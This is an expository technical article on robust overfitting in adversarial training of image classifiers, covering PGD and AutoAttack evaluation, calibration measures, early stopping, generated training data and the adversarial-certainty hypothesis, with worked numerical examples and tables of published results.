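# Robust overfitting and rising overconfidence in adversarial training

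## Adversarial training, confidence and calibration

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. It generates these images during training and fits the classifier to them instead of to the originals. It has held up better than most other defences, many of which later attacks defeated. However, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy on perturbed test images tends to peak partway through training and then fall, while the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, showed that the classifier also grows more confident in its predictions as training continues, whether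 they are right or wrong. Researchers disagree about how far the rising confidence explains the falling accuracy, and the disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions of both.

### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small over images x with correct labels y. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside that average:

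$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is an attack, which searches an allowed set S for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on a given image. The outer problem is training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

Most experiments on robust overfitting use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The usual set S allows each colour value in an image to change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Papers write this as an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, because they rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest absolute entry.

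Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates a solution by repeating one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

If a pixel's red value is 120, the attack can change it to anything between 112 and 128. The attack starts from a random point in that interval, say 125, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the gradient at this red value is positive, raising the value raises the loss, so a step of size α = 2 moves it to 127. If the gradient is positive again, the next step would move the value to 129, which is out of bounds, so the projection Π sets it to 128. The attack updates all 3,072 colour values in the image this way at the same time. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2, which can move a value by up to 14 levels, nearly the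 full width of the interval.

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image, with the original label. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this step because it shows that the gradient of the loss at an exact inner maximum also gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for real networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in practice Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on perturbed images fall steadily. When the same image comes round again, the weights have changed and the attack starts afresh. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast is better than free* that training with N attack steps typically takes N times as long as ordinary training, because every attack step needs another gradient computation.

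Their remedy was to train with a single large step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This one-step training can suddenly collapse when the network overfits to the weak attack, and accuracy under PGD can then drop to zero. Wong and colleagues called this collapse catastrophic overfitting, which is different from robust overfitting.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack is named, and it is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might find perturbations that this one missed.

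### Cross-entropy and confidence

For each image the last layer of the network produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The loss is nearly always cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability on the correct class. A true-class probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and 0.99 gives 0.01. A uniform guess over ten classes gives 2.30. The loss has no upper bound, and a confidently wrong prediction that puts only 0.01 on the correct class has a loss of 4.61, twice that of the uniform guess.

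It helps to write the loss as $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if k is the correct class. In vector form, with **y** for the one-hot label (1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere), the gradient is

$$\nabla_z L = p - \mathbf{y}$$

At a true-class probability of 0.6, the network already classifies the image correctly, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit is −0.4, so gradient descent keeps raising that logit and lowering the others. At 0.99 the gradient is forty times weaker, but it never reaches zero for finite logits.

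One easy way to lower the loss further is to make all the logits larger. Suppose a three-class network outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Double the logits and they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with the same prediction. If that prediction is right, the loss drops from 0.41 to 0.14. If the correct class was the one in second place, the loss rises from 1.41 to 2.14. On a training set where nearly every prediction is right, larger logits pay off almost everywhere. On a test set with many mistakes they can be costly. (Temperature scaling, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses as a baseline, exploits the same fact after training: it rescales the logits by one fitted number and leaves accuracy alone.)

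*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that an ordinarily trained network can also keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident after it classifies almost all its training images correctly. In the paper's experiment with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, cross-entropy on test images got worse late in training while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were overfitting, but its predicted classes were not. In adversarial training, the predicted classes for perturbed test images get worse too, which still needs explaining.

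### Why AutoAttack is a stricter test than PGD

High confidence also causes trouble for anyone measuring robustness. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image, which by the chain rule is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to 0. In finite-precision arithmetic the gradient can then be exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, observed that scaling up a network's logits can cause this without changing any of its decisions. PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 defence whose image gradients were zero almost everywhere. When Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much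 lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

AutoAttack, their replacement, runs four attacks on each image and counts the network as correct only if it withstands all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a ratio of differences between logits as its loss, so multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

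When Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic defences with AutoAttack, 13 scored more than ten percentage points below the figure in the original paper, and one fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Plain adversarial training lost less accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues dropped from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one from Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.42%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds every weakness. Overestimated robustness remains a problem. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, sometimes yields PGD accuracy far above its AutoAttack accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) score between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack at the usual budget, and between 82% and 94% on clean images.

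A remedy that works by changing a network's confidence may change how effective PGD is without changing the network's robustness, so an improvement under PGD alone is weak evidence of greater robustness.

### Expected calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In the example of Guo and colleagues, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

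$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

In an invented example with two bins, an adversarially trained network classifies ten test images twice, once after an attack and once clean.

| Images | Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test adversaries | 0 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
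| Test adversaries | 0.5 to 1 | 5 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Clean test images | 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Clean test images | 0.5 to 1 | 8 | 0.80 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25 on the test adversaries (test images perturbed against the current network) and 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17 on the clean images. The network is overconfident in both bins under attack but underconfident in both on clean images. This can happen because the attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 40% but lowers mean confidence only from 0.73 to 0.65. Lowering every confidence a little would improve calibration on the adversaries and worsen it on the clean images.

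Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A bad classifier can also have a low ECE. For example, a classifier that assigned 0.1 to each of ten equally common classes for every image would be right 10% of the time and have an ECE of zero. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, warn that ECE values are hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. Many adversarially trained networks fall below 50% under attack.

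Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence as 1 minus the mean confidence on correct ones. Under that definition, a network that is always 0.8 confident and right 80% of the time has an overconfidence of 0.8, although it is perfectly calibrated. From here on, we instead use "overconfident" to mean that confidence exceeds accuracy.

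### Three quantities to keep apart

There is decent evidence that real networks behave somewhat like the one in the table. Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained counterparts and found the robust ones generally less confident on both clean and perturbed images, though lower confidence did not always bring better calibration on clean data. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that adversarial training makes predictions less confident than the true class probabilities warrant, whereas ordinary training converges on those probabilities.

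Calibration under attack differs from calibration on clean images and depends on the stage of training. Yu and colleagues measured ECE over a single run of PGD adversarial training. On clean test images, the network was better calibrated than an ordinarily trained one. On test adversaries made with ten-step PGD, its ECE was 0.18 at the best checkpoint (the saved network with the highest robust accuracy) and 0.43 at the end of training. Under Square Attack, which does not use gradients, ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.39, so the deterioration is not limited to gradient-based attacks. Adversarially trained networks can therefore be underconfident on clean images and still become badly overconfident on test adversaries late in training.

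Calibration on clean test images, calibration on test adversaries, and confidence on training adversaries (training images perturbed against the current network) are three separate measurements. Several explanations of robust overfitting start from the third, because the gradient p − **y** acts on it directly. A network can be highly confident on training adversaries and still be perfectly calibrated on them, for example if it gets 99% of them right with confidence 0.99. If its confidence is also 0.99 on test adversaries but it gets only 45% of those right, its ECE on them is 0.54.

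## The late fall in robust accuracy, and early stopping

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting by repeating an older experiment and running it to the end. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels in each layer, on CIFAR-10 using Mądry and colleagues' method for 200 epochs (passes over the training set). They perturbed each training image with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, within the usual budget of 8/255, and tested the network against the same kind of attack throughout the run. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

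The learning curves look ordinary up to epoch 100. Just after the first drop in the learning rate, robust test error falls to 43.2%. It then rises, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the loss on adversarial training examples keeps falling. Clean test error falls slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. Anyone who monitored only training loss and clean accuracy would therefore keep the last checkpoint, even though its robust error is 8.2 points higher than the best checkpoint's.

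Robust accuracy also falls under AutoAttack, which matters because PGD can easily mislead. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a smaller, 18-layer network) whose accuracy fell between its best and last checkpoints from 50.7% to 41.4% under twenty-step PGD, and from 47.7% to 40.2% under AutoAttack. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the best and last checkpoints image by image, and finds that some test images withstand the attack only at the best checkpoint, even though the network still classifies their clean versions correctly at the last. That fits the nearly flat clean error in Rice and colleagues' run.

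### Other datasets and training methods

Rice and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on other datasets and with a second perturbation budget. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each colour value, while the added ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The table gives test error in percent, and the clean error under "best" is from the checkpoint with the lowest robust error.

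| Dataset | Budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
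| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

The ImageNet rows have the largest rises but are the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues started from published robust models and kept training them. For the ℓ∞ model, robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7% at the best checkpoint, then rose to an average of 85.5% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of almost nine points. Clean error also rose steeply, so these networks got worse at classifying images in general, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. The SVHN and CIFAR rows are therefore better evidence for a problem specific to robustness. The table lists no radius for the ImageNet ℓ2 budget because the paper gives three different ones.

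TRADES adds a term to the loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and its published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 was considered a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to convergence, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. The released code trains for only 76 epochs and lowers the learning rate after 75, so it stops almost exactly when robust accuracy peaks. With the same architecture and the same twenty-step attack, plain PGD training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from stopping early, and Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms.

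One-step FGSM training also overfits in this way, with robust error rising from 53.7% to 59.8%, even when it avoids catastrophic overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected by testing the network on its training images with a stronger attack, but detecting robust overfitting requires held-out data because it does not show up on the training images.

### Learning-rate schedules

The CIFAR-10 peak comes right after a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues tried replacing this drop with four gentler schedules on a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18: many small steps down over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine-shaped decline, and a cyclic schedule that rises and then falls. The curves became smoother, but robust error still rose after its minimum, and that minimum was higher with every alternative than with the sudden drop.

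Adjusting the sudden drop in learning rate had a small effect. Lowering the rate to 0.006 at epoch 100 instead of 0.01 improved the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, and using an initial rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 worsened it to 51.0%. Overfitting occurred in all these runs. Yu and colleagues likewise found that a cosine schedule changes when robust accuracy begins to fall but does not prevent the fall.

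Robust overfitting can also begin without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust test error began rising before any decay, after only nine epochs in the ℓ2 run. Rice and colleagues suggest that the learning rate was already low enough for robust overfitting to start.

A short enough training schedule can avoid robust overfitting, and amounts to early stopping at a time fixed in advance. With FGSM training and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, the final network had 53.2% robust error, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch FGSM run. The number of epochs has to be right, since a shorter run underfits and a longer one overfits.

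### Why a larger network helps and longer training hurts

In classical statistics, a model that is too flexible fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new data. But as deep networks get larger, their test error can fall, rise and then fall again. Researchers have used this pattern, known as double descent, to explain why very large networks seldom overfit in ordinary training. Longer training also lets a network fit more complicated functions, so by the same reasoning it should be harmless.

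To separate the effect of model size from overfitting during training, Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of the same depth and different widths. As width increased, robust test error at the end of training followed a double descent curve, and it kept falling beyond a width factor of about 5. Every network still overfitted during training. At width factor 10, robust error was 43.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.4% at the end. At width factor 20, the largest their hardware could run, it was 41.8% and 48.8%. Doubling the width reduced the error by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 2.6 at the end. Using the best checkpoint instead of the final one reduced it more, by 8.2 points at width factor 10 and 7.0 at width factor 20.

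Their experiments show that size and training time have separate effects, but they don't establish a mechanism. One clue is that at every width, the best checkpoint had a higher robust error on the training set than the final network. Plausibly, a wider network finds better features early on, while extra epochs let a network of any width fit the particular adversarial examples it trains on more closely, with no benefit on new images. Double descent in network size is compatible with this but doesn't explain it.

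### Early stopping as a procedure

Early stopping means keeping the weights from the point in training where held-out performance was best. To choose that point without using the test set, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation. During training, they used PGD to perturb these images against the current weights and recorded the robust error. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation error and evaluated it on the test set.

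For a PreActResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen in this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. (Both are higher than the 43.2% above because the network is smaller.) The validation curve followed the test curve closely.

A set of 1,000 images is enough to choose a checkpoint. At an error rate of 47%, an estimate from 1,000 independent images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That is far too large to rank neighbouring checkpoints, but small enough to detect a fall of several points over many epochs, and picking a checkpoint slightly to one side of the peak loses little robust accuracy. The difference of 0.2 points between the two selection methods is smaller than the sampling error of the 10,000-image test set, which is about half a point.

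Choosing checkpoints on the test set did little damage in this case, but it still makes results look better than they are, and it favours methods whose test error fluctuates a lot between epochs. Rice and colleagues urged researchers to use validation sets for this reason. The problem persists in recent work, and Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* that their own way of choosing checkpoints may bias their results.

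### Other remedies, and why extra data was the exception

Rice and colleagues then tested standard methods for reducing overfitting on the same PreActResNet-18, tuning each one. ℓ1 regularisation penalises the absolute values of the weights, and ℓ2 regularisation penalises their squares. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. The last method adds 500,000 unlabelled images to the training set, using labels assigned by an ordinarily trained classifier.

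| Method | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, final (%) | Clean error, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 23.0 |

For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint chosen on the validation images. The paper gives two figures for the final error with the ℓ2 penalty, but the comparison is the same with either. Without early stopping, no method had a final error below 46.9%. With early stopping added, the penalties, cutout and mixup reached 46.3% at best, hardly an improvement.

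These methods are hard to tune. A weak penalty leaves the overfitting in place, while a strong one removes the gap between training and test error only by making the network do badly on both. Cutout has the same problem with its patch size. Mixup came closer to working, since robust test error declined over the run, but the decline was noisy and the final error was no better than with early stopping.

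Extra images were the only addition that clearly improved the best checkpoint, lowering its robust test error from 46.7% to 40.2%. The final checkpoint's error was 6.9 points higher than the best one's, but Rice and colleagues attribute most of that gap to noise rather than overfitting. After training converged, the smoothed curve of robust test error was fairly flat, but individual epochs varied over a range of almost ten points. Early stopping was still useful because it could pick a good epoch.

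This method is probably the exception because it supplies new images, whereas the others restrict how the network fits the same 50,000 images or present variations of them. Earlier theoretical work had argued that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. If so, a network that has only 50,000 images will run out of generally useful patterns and start to fit details of the training adversaries. The experiment is consistent with that account, but besides enlarging the dataset, it doubled the computation per epoch and drew half of every batch from a different collection of images.

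### Large sets of generated images

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce extra CIFAR-10 images, and varied how many they used while keeping the amount of training fixed at 400 epochs of 50,000 images each. The accuracies below are for a Wide ResNet under AutoAttack.

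| Generated images | Best epoch | Accuracy, best epoch (%) | Accuracy, last epoch (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | −0.02 |

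The late fall shrinks steadily and is gone at 500,000 images, while the peak moves from the first quarter of training to the end. All these networks used the TRADES loss, weight averaging and slightly softened labels, so the table does not show the effect of adding only generated data to plain PGD training. But those three techniques alone did not prevent a fall of nine points in the first row.

With generated images, longer training also helps instead of hurting. Without them, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, and the final accuracy stayed near 45%. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Wang and colleagues conclude that early stopping matters less in this setting, but they keep it as a default because it does no harm.

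The number of generated images seems to matter because it determines how often the network sees each image. In their experiments with up to a million generated images, 30% of each epoch came from the original training set and 70% from the generated set. Without generated images, the network sees every original image 400 times. With 50,000 generated images, these proportions imply that it sees each original 120 times and each generated image about 280 times, and accuracy still falls by almost seven points. With 500,000, it sees each generated image about 28 times, and the fall disappears. Repetition lets the network fit an individual image and its adversaries, and most of the images in the larger sets appear too rarely for that. Robust accuracy on the training data also fell as the generated set grew, as one would expect if the network was fitting individual images less closely.

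The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so these gains required no new photographs, but they did depend on the quality of the generated images. When Wang and colleagues cut the generator to five sampling steps, its images became much less realistic, and training with a million of them gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 57.78%, compared with 63.35% at twenty steps. With a million generated images, neither cutout nor four more elaborate schemes improved robust accuracy over ordinary cropping and flipping.

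Robust overfitting therefore still occurs in adversarial training on the original 50,000 images, as Yan and colleagues' 2026 results below confirm, but generating half a million good images and training on them may prevent almost all of it.

### The size of the perturbation

The fall also depends on how strongly the attack perturbs the images. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting was more severe at larger budgets and relatively mild at 2/255. Yu and colleagues found that test accuracy can even rise overall when perturbations are small. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) likewise reports overfitting with strong training attacks and none with weak ones.

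Large perturbations alone are not enough to cause robust overfitting. When Yu and colleagues trained on images with Gaussian noise or random pixels instead of adversarial perturbations, training and test accuracy both kept increasing after the learning rate dropped, even with extremely strong noise. Unlike this noise, an adversarial perturbation depends on the current network and targets its weaknesses. There is also no single perturbation budget below which training is safe. Rice and colleagues' ℓ∞ ImageNet network deteriorated at 4/255, although its clean accuracy also collapsed, so this may not be the same problem.

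### Calibration at the best and last checkpoints

Rice and colleagues measured error and loss, but not calibration. Their robust test loss rises late in training. Cross-entropy can rise because the network makes more mistakes, because it becomes more confident in the mistakes it already made, or both, and the cause cannot be determined from their results.

In one run, Yu and colleagues measured an ECE on test adversaries of 0.18 at the best checkpoint and 0.43 at the last. If a network is overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Their ResNet-18 accuracies under PGD were 50.7% and 41.4%, which would imply a mean confidence of about 0.69 at the best checkpoint and 0.84 at the last. Lower accuracy would then account for about 0.09 of the increase in ECE, and higher confidence for the other 0.16. This estimate is crude, because the accuracies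 come from a twenty-step attack and the ECE values from a ten-step one, and the network may not be overconfident in every bin. Still, the fall in accuracy alone looks too small to explain the worse calibration.

For this network, early stopping improved both robust accuracy and calibration on test adversaries, although the checkpoint was chosen only for its robust accuracy. It is less clear whether early stopping also improved calibration on clean images, because Yu and colleagues give no ECE values for clean images at the two checkpoints. These results also come from a single network and may not hold for others.

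### Costs and limits of early stopping

Early stopping requires little extra data or computation. Holding out 1,000 images removes 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and attacking them once per epoch adds roughly 2% to the computation needed to generate adversarial examples. Stopping soon after the peak, instead of training to epoch 200 and then returning to the best checkpoint, can save nearly half the computation.

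The main drawback of early stopping is that it gives up clean accuracy, which often keeps improving after robust accuracy has peaked. Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 80.7% clean accuracy at its best robust checkpoint and 82.4% at the end of training. The difference was larger for the PreActResNet-18 that Yan and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser. They also trained the same network with AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately, and with Muon, which orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix.

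| Optimiser | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) | Clean accuracy, best (%) | Clean accuracy, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.81 | 41.73 | 78.60 | 82.37 |
| AdamW | 39.64 | 38.63 | 65.18 | 69.22 |
| Muon | 43.86 | 43.68 | 78.04 | 85.74 |

With SGD, early stopping raises robust accuracy by 4.1 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 points. Muon hardly overfits, so its best and last checkpoints are close in robust accuracy, but its best is about two points less robust than SGD's. Someone who cares only about robustness would therefore choose the early-stopped SGD network, while someone who also cares about clean accuracy might well prefer Muon's last checkpoint, which is 7.1 points more accurate on clean images.

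*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar example. Its method, BETA-AT, is a bilevel version of adversarial training in which the attack and the training step have separate objectives. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaks and then falls under ordinary adversarial training, but not under BETA-AT. BETA-AT is much more robust than the standard methods at the last checkpoint, but the results are comparable once those methods use early stopping. A new method that beats only the last checkpoint of plain adversarial training may therefore be no better than early stopping with 1,000 validation images.

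Early stopping also does not address the cause of the fall, and it cannot raise the peak. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best checkpoint trained without generated images had an AutoAttack accuracy of about 54%, while networks trained on enough generated images reached 63% or more without needing to stop early. Further training could still be useful if it did not make the network fit its adversarial training examples so closely.

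## Growing certainty on training adversaries as a possible cause

Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, suggest that robust accuracy falls late in training because the network grows more certain about its training adversaries. They argue that the attack eventually stops producing training images that are ambiguous to the network, so the network no longer trains on ambiguous adversaries, although they still appear at test time. If this is right, keeping the training adversaries ambiguous should raise robust test accuracy and shrink the late fall.

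Zhang and colleagues call this certainty overconfidence, although it need not exceed the network's accuracy on those adversaries.

### Heatmaps of the best and last checkpoints

The idea came from a comparison of two checkpoints from one CIFAR-10 run. Zhang and colleagues attacked the best and last checkpoints with ten-step PGD, on both training and test images, and drew a heatmap for each of the four combinations. Each row of a heatmap is a true class j, each column is a predicted class k, and the cell where they meet contains the share of class-j adversaries that the network assigns to class k:

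$$\mathrm{HM}_{j,k} = \frac{\#\{\text{adversaries of class } j \text{ that the network labels } k\}}{\#\{\text{adversaries of class } j\}}$$

For example, if the network labels 400 of the 1,000 perturbed test images of cats as cats and 250 as dogs, the cat row has 0.40 in the cat column and 0.25 in the dog column.

On training adversaries, the last checkpoint's predictions cluster on the heatmap's diagonal, where the predicted class is the true one, while the best checkpoint's are more spread out. The training and test heatmaps also look much more alike for the best checkpoint than for the last.

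These heatmaps are weak evidence about confidence because they count predicted labels and leave out the probabilities. The diagonal is the robust accuracy for each class. It would be perfect whether the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.99 or 0.4, as long as every other class got less. The four heatmaps therefore mostly repeat what the learning curves showed.

The paper's first summary measure, label-level variance, has the same limitation. It is the standard deviation of the ten shares in a row. Whatever the network's confidence, a row with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere scores 0.30, and a row with 0.55 on the diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere scores 0.15.

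### Adversarial certainty

The second measure, adversarial certainty, uses the logits. For each image x in a set S, PGD makes an adversary x′ against the network itself. Adversarial certainty is the variance of the K logits on x′, averaged over the set:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(z_k(x') - \bar z(x')\big)^2$$

Here $\bar z(x')$ is the mean of the K logits. The three-class logits from earlier, 2, 1 and 0, have a mean of 1 and squared deviations of 1, 0 and 1, so their variance is 2/3. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 gives a mean of 2 and squared deviations of 4, 0 and 4, so the variance is 8/3. The prediction stays the same, but confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87 and adversarial certainty quadruples.

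Zhang and colleagues grouped the training adversaries by true class and found that adversarial certainty was higher at the last checkpoint than at the best one. This is better evidence than the heatmaps because it shows that the logits themselves moved further apart.

Logit variance and confidence can move in opposite directions. Suppose a ten-class network outputs a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. The variance is 2.25 and the confidence is 0.94. If it outputs 5 for two classes and 0 for the other eight, the variance rises to 4 but the confidence falls to 0.49. The second output counts as more certain by variance, even though it gives two classes equal probability. A fall in adversarial certainty could therefore mean lower confidence, fewer ties between two classes, or smaller logits in general.

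### A theorem for a linear classifier

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that links certainty to robustness in a much simpler problem. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature $x_1$, which equals y with probability p > 1/2 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of ηy, where η is a small positive number. The classifier is linear:

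$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1}}{w}\Big), \qquad w > 0$$

A larger w makes the model rely more on the strong feature. The attack does not change the strong feature but shifts the mean of each weak feature from ηy to (η − ε)y, so a larger ε makes the attack stronger.

The theorem covers training attacks with ε between η − w/d and η, and a stronger test attack with ε between η and 2η. Within these ranges, a stronger training attack lowers adversarial certainty. It also gives higher robust accuracy under the test attack after one gradient step on w.

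An invented example helps to show why. Let p = 0.9, d = 100, η = 0.1 and w = 5.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training adversaries | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial certainty, as the proof defines it | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| Gradient of that accuracy with respect to w | 0.018 | 0.028 |

At ε = 0.10, the attack makes the weak features useless on average. The gradient is larger, so one training step raises w more and moves the classifier further towards the strong feature, which the test attack cannot change.

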